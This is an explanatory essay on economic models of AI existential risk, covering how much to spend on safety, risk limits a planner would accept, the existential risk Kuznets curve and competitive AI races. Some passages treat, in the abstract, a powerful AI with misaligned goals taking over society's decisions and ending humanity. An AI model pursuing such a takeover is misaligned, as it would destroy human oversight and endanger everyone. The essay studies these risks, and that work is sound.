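A planner who can't stop AI may still be able to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI is coming anyway and asks what share of national income should be spent on reducing the danger.

He begins by comparing AI with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit that risk, mostly by doing less business. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, which suggests that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

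Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with two other economists, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44 percent of them. The pandemic is also weaker evidence of what people would pay for safety from AI because that safety is a public good, whereas people who stayed at home in 2020 directly lowered their own chance of falling ill.

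Jones's model has one typical American who decides for the country and cares only about their own life. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million. If the danger comes in ten years, 30 of the 40 remaining years are at stake, which after discounting are worth about 120 years of consumption.
2. The risk of extinction is 1 percent, and money can remove at most half of it. Removing that half is worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 60 percent of one year's consumption.
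3. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and each further dollar removes less.

On these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent.

All of these inputs are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, usually because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on whether safety research works, and there is very little evidence about that at this scale.

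Jones does not compare richer and poorer societies, but his equations allow it. Suppose that a dollar buys the same amount of safety everywhere, that γ is 2 as in his main case, and that consumption stays flat after the danger passes. A society twice as rich as the United States would spend about 18 percent of its GDP on safety instead of 15.8 percent, or more than twice as many dollars. A society half as rich would spend nothing, because its people need the money more and each percent of their income buys less safety. This supports the idea that safety is a luxury. But doubling wealth only lowers the remaining risk from 0.67 percent to about 0.54 percent, because spending can remove at most half of the original 1 percent.

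### A planner who would refuse almost any risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions than Jones. They study an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals match human interests, growth rises from 1.75 percent a year to perhaps 30 percent. If they don't, everyone dies. A benevolent planner compares this gamble with a world in which no takeover happens.

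The planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction with a discount rate of 3 percent and γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. The limit is 45 percent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept 4.9 percent.

Most of that gap comes from how well off people are in the two models. Growiec and Prettner's reported limits correspond to a starting consumption about 47,000 times the subsistence level, below which people die. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. With Jones's ratio, their limit would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their conclusion that a planner should refuse nearly any risk therefore depends on a value of life many times higher than the one US regulators use. At a limit of 16 percent, the decision would be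 close for anyone who shares the risk estimates of 10 to 25 percent that Growiec and Prettner attribute to some heads of AI companies.

In their results, a planner who is already rich accepts less risk, but the prospect of getting rich faster makes the planner accept more. With γ = 1.5, the accepted risk nearly triples, from 0.11 to 0.30 percent, as the growth expected from AI rises from 5 to 40 percent a year. AI could therefore make a society more cautious by enriching it, while the prospect of further gains would make it less cautious. This second effect is limited when γ is above 1.

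Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make the AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up to 87.5 percent of consumption every year from then on to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in their example grows by 30 percent a year, so people would be back at today's living standards within seven years.

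Growiec and Prettner are not persuaded by the argument from longer lives. AI might reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they think an AI with the wrong goals would be several orders of magnitude more dangerous than all of these. That is a fair answer to someone who wants AI in order to prevent extinction from other causes, but it does not answer Jones and Bostrom, who are concerned with ordinary deaths from age and disease, about 170,000 a day by Bostrom's count. Growiec and Prettner give a better reply elsewhere in the paper, which is that humanity survives the deaths of individuals because others can have children, but it cannot recover from extinction. A planner might reasonably take more care over a risk to everyone at once than over the same risk to each person separately.

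### Whose attitude to risk counts

Each of these models has a single decision-maker. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones uses a planner who adds up everyone's well-being, and in his later paper the decision-maker is a selfish typical American. Bostrom's planner acts on behalf of everyone now alive. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that adapts Jones's equations, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if".

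If a few people decide instead, their attitudes to risk replace the public's. Jones told Gilson that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders or the heads of AI companies to make the choice, and judge from their careers that they are unusually willing to take risks. In their model, a decision-maker with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent risk, while the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept 0.28 percent. No plausible rise in national income would change the accepted risk by nearly as much.

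The stopping rule implies that very rich people should be very careful. If γ = 2, a year of life for someone who consumes $4 million a year, 100 times Jones's average, is worth about 700 years of their consumption. They should therefore refuse to run an AI that brings 10 percent growth if its hazard is above roughly 0.014 percent a year. The heads of the leading AI companies are rich and have given far higher estimates of the danger, but they are still building the technology.

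Several things could explain this. They may have a lower γ than most people. They may be hoping for much longer lives, in which case Jones's limits of 25 to 30 percent would cover the risks they describe. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AI sooner, and these may not lose value with wealth as consumption does. Or they may expect their rivals to continue regardless, in which case stopping would not remove the danger and the rule would no longer apply. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also finds that selfish decision-makers who want to live should take even bigger risks than a planner acting for humanity.

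## Whether growth carries a society past its dangerous period

Jones's stopping rule covers a single AI whose danger ends when the planner switches it off. But a society that survives one dangerous technology goes on to develop others, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this longer process. They suggest that a society can become advanced enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to pay much for safety, and that growth eventually makes it rich enough. The hazard rate would then first rise and later fall. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have drawn for pollution.

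The argument has gone through several versions. In Aschenbrenner's first draft of September 2019 and his 2020 working paper, a planner divides a growing population of researchers between technology that raises consumption and technology that improves safety. In 2024 he and Trammell replaced this with a simpler model, in which technology advances at a steady rate and the planner decides only how much consumption to give up for safety. Their December 2025 version gives more attention to the growth rate that minimizes total risk. They think this rate "may easily be high", and that below it, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

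### Why standing still can be dangerous

Some technologies are dangerous for as long as people have them. A country with nuclear weapons runs some risk of nuclear war every year, even if it never builds more weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Their simplest model includes only state risk and no safety policy.

Total risk then depends on how dangerous each level of technology is and how long society stays there. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level, so if later technology makes the world safe, a fast-growing society faces less risk before reaching that point. If technology never makes the world safe, catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster growth doesn't raise the total risk. Ending growth permanently also leads to catastrophe, because the yearly risk never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk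 might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repeats would end in disaster.

They point out two large gaps in this reasoning. It gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall, and it assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up equally. An AI boom would break that assumption if it brought forward the ability to design a deadly virus by ten years but the ability to stop one by only two.

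### When the planner starts to buy safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, the 2024 model adds a planner. Let A be the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x the share of it that they actually consume:

C = A × x

The rest goes on safety. Some of it pays for things like pandemic detection, and some is output that society loses by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

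δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α measures how much new technology adds to the hazard if policy stays the same, and β measures how much sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, while giving up 10 percent of consumption cuts it by 19 percent. They require β to be larger than α, so that a society can always become safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all its new output into safety. Without that condition, people could stay safe only by consuming less and less, which would destroy civilization in another way.

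Each year the planner chooses x to maximize well-being from present and future consumption, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe ends all consumption. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Growth is 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent and γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the remaining values so that in 2024 the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and a year of life is worth four years of consumption.

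At first this planner spends nothing on safety because it would cost more than it is worth. When the equations are solved for 2024, the planner values the future of civilization at about 210 years of current consumption. Giving up 1 percent of a year's consumption would lower that year's hazard by about 0.002 percentage points, which is worth about 0.45 percent of a year's consumption, less than half of what the planner would give up.

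Over the next 25 years, new technology raises the hazard to 0.18 percent. People also become richer, so losing a given share of their consumption matters less to them, and the future is now worth about 280 years of consumption. Around 2049, the benefit of the sacrifice first equals the loss. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of output, and the hazard falls.

The date when the planner starts spending on safety depends heavily on how dangerous the world already is. If the hazard in 2024 were above roughly 0.25 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the same planner would start immediately. Anyone who thinks AI carries a risk of several percent over the next decade puts the hazard well above that threshold, and should want large sacrifices for safety at today's level of wealth.

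Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the sudden switch in 2049 is unrealistic, since people have spent more on preventing catastrophes over the past century while the danger was arguably rising. In an appendix, they change the formula so that the first safety measures are extremely effective for the money. The planner then spends a little from early on and increases spending smoothly, and the hazard still rises before it falls.

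### Why survival requires γ above 1

Once the planner is buying safety, a slightly larger share for consumption must be worth exactly as much as the danger it adds. In symbols,

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × value of the future

The left side is the value of a proportional rise in consumption. With γ = 1.5, this value halves whenever consumption quadruples. The value of the future can't grow much, because utility has a ceiling, so the hazard has to fall by about half too. A richer planner accepts less danger because further growth in consumption would add little to utility.

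Civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard also falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. When γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, which is fast enough. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and the simulation's other values, the hazard in year t is eventually about 1/t. Society then has an even chance of getting from year 1,000 to year 2,000, another even chance of getting from year 2,000 to year 4,000, and so on for each doubling, so its chance of surviving forever is zero.

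With γ below 1, the hazard never approaches zero, because utility has no upper limit and the gains from more consumption always justify a constant risk. Growth can then shorten civilization's expected life. A society that stopped growing at a primitive level might face a tiny hazard and last a very long time, whereas a growing one would soon reach the higher, permanent hazard that its planner considers worthwhile.

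### How fast the hazard falls

In the simulation, civilization has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from 2024 onward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show the path as a graph. Solving their equations with the same values gives approximate figures for individual years:

| Year | Hazard per year | Share of potential consumption given up | Consumption compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.11% | none | 1 |
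| 2049 | 0.18% | none | 1.6 times |
| 2149 | 0.11% | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 2249 | 0.07% | 92% | 7.6 times |

The hazard takes until about 2149 to return to its 2024 level, and by then the planner is giving up more than two-thirds of what society could consume. About nine-tenths of the total risk after 2024 comes while the hazard is falling from its peak.

The paper also gives a formula for how fast the hazard falls in the long run, where g is the growth rate of technology:

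g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't calculate a rate of decline, but with the simulation's values the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, which means it takes about 170 years to halve.

The hazard falls so slowly in this model because growth increases the danger while also making people care much more about safety, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose technology doubles once the planner is already buying safety. If policy stayed the same, the hazard would double. The planner responds by cutting the consumed share of output by about a third, which by itself would reduce the hazard by 56 percent. Together, these changes leave the hazard only 13 percent lower than before.

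Greater patience reduces the hazard more than growth does. Halving the planner's discount rate would eventually cut the hazard by about 43 percent. With these values of α and β, growth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

Other reasonable assumptions make the decline faster, though still slow. Raising γ to 3 makes it 1 percent a year, with a halving time of about 70 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get the same rate with γ = 1.5 in a version where safety comes from layers of safeguards, any of which can prevent a catastrophe if the others fail. That version assumes the safeguards fail independently, which may be too optimistic for AI systems that share the same flaws.

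This process is very slow compared with AI development. When Aschenbrenner posted his first draft online as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually concerned the next 20 to 100. The reader also noticed that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. Timelines have shortened since then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI could go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything in 18 months. Under the long-run formula, 2 percent growth would lower the hazard by 0.6 percent of its initial level over those 18 months.

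AI might also make the economy grow much faster. If it grew by 20 percent a year, the hazard would eventually fall by 4 percent a year and halve in about 17 years. But the hazard would fall by only 6 percent during an 18-month transition. For rising wealth to halve it in that time, the economy would have to grow about tenfold every year.

In this model, faster growth reduces risk mainly by shortening the time society spends at each level of technology. If growth rose permanently from 2 to 20 percent, society would pass through every level in a tenth of the time. Total risk would fall by at least nine-tenths, and the chance of survival would rise from 65 percent to at least about 96 percent. The wealth effect is still essential, because without it the hazard would rise forever and nobody would survive, however fast the economy grew.

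A smaller change gives a much smaller benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead in 2024 and then grew at its usual rate, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The planner follows the same policy at each level of technology as before, so the gain comes entirely from skipping ten years of a hazard slightly above 0.1 percent a year. A temporary boom would lower the chance of survival. If technology rose by 10 percent in 2024 and later returned to its old path, the hazard would be 10 percent higher during the boom, because the planner would still not be rich enough to start spending on safety.

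### When the danger comes from developing the technology

State risk naturally describes the danger from a nuclear arsenal, but it may not describe AI as well, because much of the worry is about what happens when someone builds a more capable system than any before it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "transition risk" for the risk from developing a new technology. Developing technology faster doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, since society still has to carry out the same experiments to reach the same level of technology.

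One model in Jones's 2016 paper treats research as a game of Russian roulette. Each new discovery has some chance of killing everyone, and that chance is the same whether discoveries come quickly or slowly. The total risk therefore depends on how many discoveries are made, not on how fast the economy grows.

Jones's model of AI works the same way. If the AI delivered the same progress twice as fast, at twice the yearly hazard, his planner would stop using it at the same level of consumption, but would get there in half the time and take the same total risk. A society that started richer would still accept less risk, because it would need less growth to reach that level.

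Hurrying could also make each experiment more dangerous, for example if developers skip tests. The table uses invented numbers for a stretch of development that normally takes ten years. The existing technology carries a risk of about 0.5 percent a year, and developing the new technology at normal speed adds 2 percent in total.

| Speed of development | State risk | Total if experiments are equally risky at any speed | Total if doubling the speed doubles the risk of each experiment |
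|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Normal | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Double | 2.5% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Four times | 1.25% | 3.25% | 9.25% |

In the last column, the safest speed is about 1.6 times normal. At lower speeds, society spends too long exposed to the risks of the technology it already has, and at higher speeds, the added danger of rushing outweighs the benefit of shortening that exposure. The December 2025 version emphasizes this kind of trade-off. According to a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), the risk-minimizing growth rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Whether the safest speed is faster or slower than today's depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which can't be determined from the model.

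The planner's response can restore the case for faster development. In the 2024 version, before the planner buys any safety, a brief acceleration raises total transition risk if doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard. Once safety spending is under way, this threshold is higher because faster development also leads the planner to spend more on safety. With the simulation's β and γ, an acceleration then raises total risk only if doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by more than 32.

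That threshold is probably much too high for AI. The formula assumes that one safety effort protects against every experiment going on at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running risky experiments. They contrast it with safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself, and say that their model overstates the benefit of running experiments at the same time. Some AI safety work, such as a published method for detecting deception, is like wastewater monitoring. But developers have to test each new model separately, so doubling the number of models doubles the number of tests needed.

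Two papers from late 2026 apply the distinction to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* takes a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during a fast transition to superhuman AI, and assumes that state risk makes up half of the cumulative hazard. If developers took twice as long and learned nothing extra about safety, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 percent. If they took half as long, it would fall to about 65 percent. Even an instantaneous transition would leave it at 50 percent, because the transition risk would remain.

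That result depends heavily on the condition about learning nothing extra. In Gan's version of the scenario, safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would halve the hazard about every 2.9 months, whereas rising wealth takes 170 years to do so in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If a laboratory in Gan's scenario does safety research first and then develops its models at the usual pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Still, it gives a plausible way for delay to reduce state risk as well as transition risk, which is impossible in a model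 where safety depends only on technology and consumption.

### Does consumption cause the danger?

The strongest criticisms of the earlier drafts were about the formula for the hazard. In those drafts, the hazard depended on how much society consumed and how many "safety goods" it produced, such as vaccines or monitoring systems.

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the 2020 draft in a series of forum posts and thought that many common objections to it were weak. They were more worried about the hazard formula, which they considered a vast simplification with little evidence behind it. Its exponents largely determine whether humanity can survive in the long run, even if everyone coordinates perfectly and cares about future people as much as about themselves. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the abstract that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and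 safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

The 2024 version partly answers them. An appendix replaces the specific formula with a broad class of hazard functions and shows that, with state risk and a well-chosen policy, a lasting acceleration never makes survival less likely. But it doesn't show that survival is possible. One of the permitted functions sets the hazard to A × x, which dooms civilization at any speed. The claim that faster is safer is therefore more robust than the claim that growth will eventually make us safe, which still depends on how well safety spending works.

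There is a little evidence on how effective safety spending is. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a β of about 87 for the first dollars spent, compared with the 2 in their simulation. They use the figure only to argue that safety spending has diminishing returns. But if it is even roughly right, the planner in their simulation should have started spending on safety long before 2049. However high β is, though, the formula limits the eventual decline in risk to 1 percent a year when γ = 1.5 and growth is 2 percent.

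The philosopher David Thorstad made a different objection to the early model while examining the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thought the Kuznets curve was the best argument for this hypothesis. But he objected that the model assumed consumption causes existential risk, when the most worrying risks seem to come from the growth of technology. Consuming less might limit climate change, but it wouldn't do much about someone who knows how to make a deadly virus.

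Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model is robust to this criticism. The hazard now depends directly on technology, and rises with it unless the planner acts. This answers part of the objection, but the new formula still lets the planner reduce any danger as far as they like by giving up enough consumption. That is reasonable for an AI that runs in a few large data centres, which a government could shut down if it gave up the services they provide. It is less reasonable for a model that anyone can download, since the danger from a single malicious user hardly depends on how much everyone else consumes. A rich society could still pay for defences against that user, and would be more willing to, but whether they worked would depend on the technology.

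### When safety policy doesn't respond

In the 2024 model, the planner always chooses the best policy, judged by their own discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that when policy isn't optimal, faster growth may do less good or even cause a catastrophe that slower growth would have avoided. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of new technology, and the hazard in year t is A divided by (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A equals the square root of 1 + t, civilization has about a 14 percent chance of lasting forever. If A equals (1 + t) to the power 1.5, that chance is zero, because safety measures don't improve fast enough to offset the new dangers.

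This matters for AI because safety rules often do follow something like a fixed schedule. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and a government that needs five years to regulate a new technology will need about that long whether the technology improves twofold or a hundredfold in the meantime. There is also no single planner, and Shulman objected to the 2019 draft partly because rivals may not choose what a planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite his later work with Thornley, which argues that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

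Some readers have taken the paper as a case against slowing AI, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. The newsletter Faster, please!, in *AI acceleration*, presented the paper as a reason to think that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." 2PM similarly concluded that caution should mean steering AI rather than slowing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do say that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome technological progress in general. But in their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. A society on the simulated path gives up 71 percent of its potential consumption for safety by 2149, a much larger sacrifice than supporters of faster AI development usually have in mind.

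Their conclusion is also about speeding up all technology. They note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Clancy (2023) argues in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years in which protective technologies move ahead of dangerous ones could be very valuable.

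AI could also take away people's chance to reduce the risk later. Growiec and Prettner accept that people who recognize a growing danger may put more effort into safety and bring the risk down along a Kuznets curve. But they point out that a powerful AI's values might become fixed before people realize how dangerous it is. Risk falls along the curve only if people can still choose safety once they are rich enough to want it.

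## What competition does to the effect of wealth

A planner spends more on safety as society grows richer, but no planner decides how fast the world builds AI. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, thought that models with a planner left out nearly the whole problem. In a comment on Aschenbrenner's early model, he argued that a planner choosing for everyone would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no nuclear weapons. That world would also have learned enough from the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19 quickly. Another reader quoted Shulman's comment in 2020 under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

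Shulman thought real governments fall short of this partly because of externalities. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people at risk, and politicians care more about their own careers than about national outcomes. A government may also fear conquest by a rival as a catastrophe in itself, and Shulman argued that this fear can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how much its citizens consume.

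Externalities make safety spending too low at every level of wealth, but on their own they don't stop people from wanting more safety as they get richer. Rivalry is a bigger problem for the argument that wealth reduces risk, because a country that slows down gives up some consumption and may also lose the race. If losing is bad enough, even very rich people may prefer to take the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise total risk when policy fails badly enough, and if Shulman is right, competition makes such failures normal.

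Another participant in the discussion was more worried about short-sightedness and ordinary commercial carelessness than about arms races. Shulman replied that a rational world government, faced with a 1 or 10 percent chance of destroying society, would delay the technology and spend immense sums on safety rather than take that chance for a little extra profit. He also doubted that patience would help much, because people who care about the distant future care more about who controls it. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists wanted a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarianism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which greater patience lowers the hazard, does not include rivals.

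### A race in which wealth plays no part

Shulman had helped build a model of such a race several years earlier. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

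A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.7. With an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from losing, so it takes the 30 percent risk of disaster. The leader then has to cut its safety to stay ahead. They keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety is down to 0.3. The follower then gives up, because it could win only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

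In general, the follower gives up when its chance of success from racing, s − lead, is no better than its payoff from losing, (1 − e) × s, where s is the leader's safety. This happens when

s = lead / e

or at complete safety if the lead is larger than e. With the same lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

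Wealth could affect the teams' choices only by changing their enmity. If people became rich enough to value their lives twice as highly, the payoffs from winning and from losing but surviving would both double, so the teams would make the same choices. Greater wealth could reduce enmity if, for example, the losers in a rich world lived almost as well as the winners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

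| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position in the race has little reason to reduce safety. If one of two such teams lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by only 5 percentage points, while its AI becomes 10 points more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. But ignorance helps only if teams don't overestimate their rivals. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which a team that overestimates its rival takes more risk than it would if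 it knew the rival's true strength.

Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two rivals keep learning, so the follower may overtake the leader, and either can wait until it understands the technology better. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), several players each decide how tightly to restrict a technology they will use against each other. They loosen the restrictions even when the harm from being wiped out far exceeds the benefit of winning. They also all end up with the same restrictions, even if some care more about catastrophe than others. This weakens the argument that rich countries will be more careful, because a rich country might want stricter limits than its rival and still not adopt them.

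### Adding consumption to the race

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines this kind of race with Jones's model of a planner, so that wealth can affect what the racers do. It is a draft bachelor's thesis, dated 9 February 2026, and still contains unfinished sentences, so it deserves less weight than a published paper. Its formulas are simple enough to check, however.

Each unit of AI use brings growth of 10 percent (g = 0.1) and a hazard of 1 percent (σ = 0.01). In Jones's model a unit is a year, while Currie counts anything that speeds up AI but adds risk. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and the one with the higher total of starting capability and AI use wins. To win, the follower must therefore use more AI than the leader, by an amount equal to the leader's head start. The winner's choice determines the risk for both teams. Enmity is the share of the winner's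 consumption that the loser goes without.

In Currie's main example, the lead is 1.8 units, enmity is 0.3 and utility is logarithmic. At the start, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The follower compares two losses:

1. If it overtakes the leader, it adds 1.8 units of AI use, which lowers everyone's chance of survival by 1 − e^(−0.018), or about 1.8 percent.
2. If it accepts defeat, it consumes 30 percent less than the winner. With logarithmic utility, that is as bad as losing 0.36 years of consumption for each year of life.

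The follower stops racing when 1.8 percent of a year of life is worth more than 0.36 years of consumption, so the value of a year of life has to reach

0.357 / 0.0178 ≈ 20 years of consumption

The planner's rule is to stop at 10. The leader would also like to stop there, but the follower would then overtake it. The leader therefore uses just enough AI to make overtaking unattractive.

| | AI use | Growth in consumption | Chance of survival |
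|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 units | 55-fold | 67% |
| Race | 140 units | about 1.2 million-fold | 25% |

These chances of survival are 67 and 25 percent, though Currie's draft prints them as 0.67 and 0.25 percent. On his measure, people's expected well-being is 6.7 under the planner, 6 without AI and 4.9 in the race, so even the winner of the race would be better off if AI did not exist.

The million-fold growth, which is not a forecast, would take each person from Jones's $40,000 to about $48 billion a year. The figure is so large because, under logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow about 22,000-fold to raise the value of a year of life from 10 years of consumption to 20.

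Currie also assumes consumption is the same whether the follower races or loses, apart from the loser's 30 percent deduction. The follower's extra AI use therefore adds danger but no growth, which is reasonable if it only makes up for a weaker start. If the extra use also brought the usual growth, the follower would have more to gain from racing and would keep racing until a year of life was worth about 30 years of consumption. The chance of survival would then be about 9 percent instead of 25 percent.

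### What happens if everyone starts richer

If everyone is ten times richer before the race begins, the planner in Currie's example uses 17 units of AI instead of 40, and the racers use 117 instead of 140. Both reduce their use by 23 units, so the gap between them stays at 100.

A tenfold increase in wealth raises the chance of survival from 67 to 84 percent under the planner and from 25 to 31 percent in the race. Greater wealth makes the race safer, but six percentage points is a small gain for so much growth. Competition reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion, 63 percent, at both levels of wealth.

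Faster growth from the AI itself has a much larger effect. If each unit brought 20 percent growth instead of 10, the racers would reach the same consumption with half as much AI, and their chance of survival would rise from 25 to 50 percent. The planner would become less cautious, because the AI would offer more growth for the same danger. The planner's chance of survival would fall from 67 to 50 percent, so the race would do no harm beyond what the planner would accept.

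Currie explains that growth benefits the loser of the race as well as the winner, so people who expect to be rich even if they lose have less reason to risk their lives to win. He isn't sure this would matter in practice, and finds it hard to imagine China dropping out because the United States promised enough economic growth for everyone.

A more dangerous technology can also make the race safer. If the hazard in the example doubles to 2 percent, the planner never uses the AI, and the racers stop after 41 units instead of 140. Their chance of survival rises from 25 to 44 percent, because overtaking the leader is now twice as dangerous. But this works only if both teams know about the danger. Currie notes that a very high risk also makes it more likely that one team badly underestimates it.

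### How curvature and enmity change the result

Currie's numerical examples for this model use logarithmic utility, whereas the main case in Jones's 2025 paper has γ = 2. The calculations in the next table use the thesis's formula for γ = 2, with the same growth, hazard, lead and starting value of life, but do not appear in the thesis.

With γ = 2, the utility of a year's consumption is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The follower stops racing when

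(7 − 1/c) × e^(−0.018) = 7 − 1/(0.7c)

which gives a c of about 3.6. The table compares this with logarithmic utility, and with a case in which the loser keeps only 1 percent of the winner's consumption.

| γ and enmity | Growth at which the planner stops | Growth at which racing stops | Risk of catastrophe in the race | Risk if everyone starts ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, enmity 0.3 | 55-fold | 1.2 million-fold | 75% | 69% |
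| γ = 2, enmity 0.3 | 1.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 12% | none |
| γ = 2, enmity 0.99 | 1.6-fold | about 800-fold | 49% | 35% |

In the second row, wealth strongly affects the race. Someone who consumes 3.6 times as much as the average American today already has most of what consumption can provide, so avoiding a 30 percent loss of consumption isn't worth a 1.8 percent risk of death. If everyone started ten times richer, nobody would race. This is direct evidence that wealth can matter even when rivals fail to coordinate, at least when losing only means having less to spend.

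The third row, in which the loser consumes 1 percent as much as the winner, is less encouraging. At today's level of wealth, the loser would live on $400 a year, which is worse than death under the formula. After 800-fold growth, the loser would have about $317,000 a year, enough that overtaking the leader isn't worth the risk. Racing then stops, but the chance of a catastrophe by that point is about one in two. Starting with ten times as much wealth lowers that chance to 35 percent.

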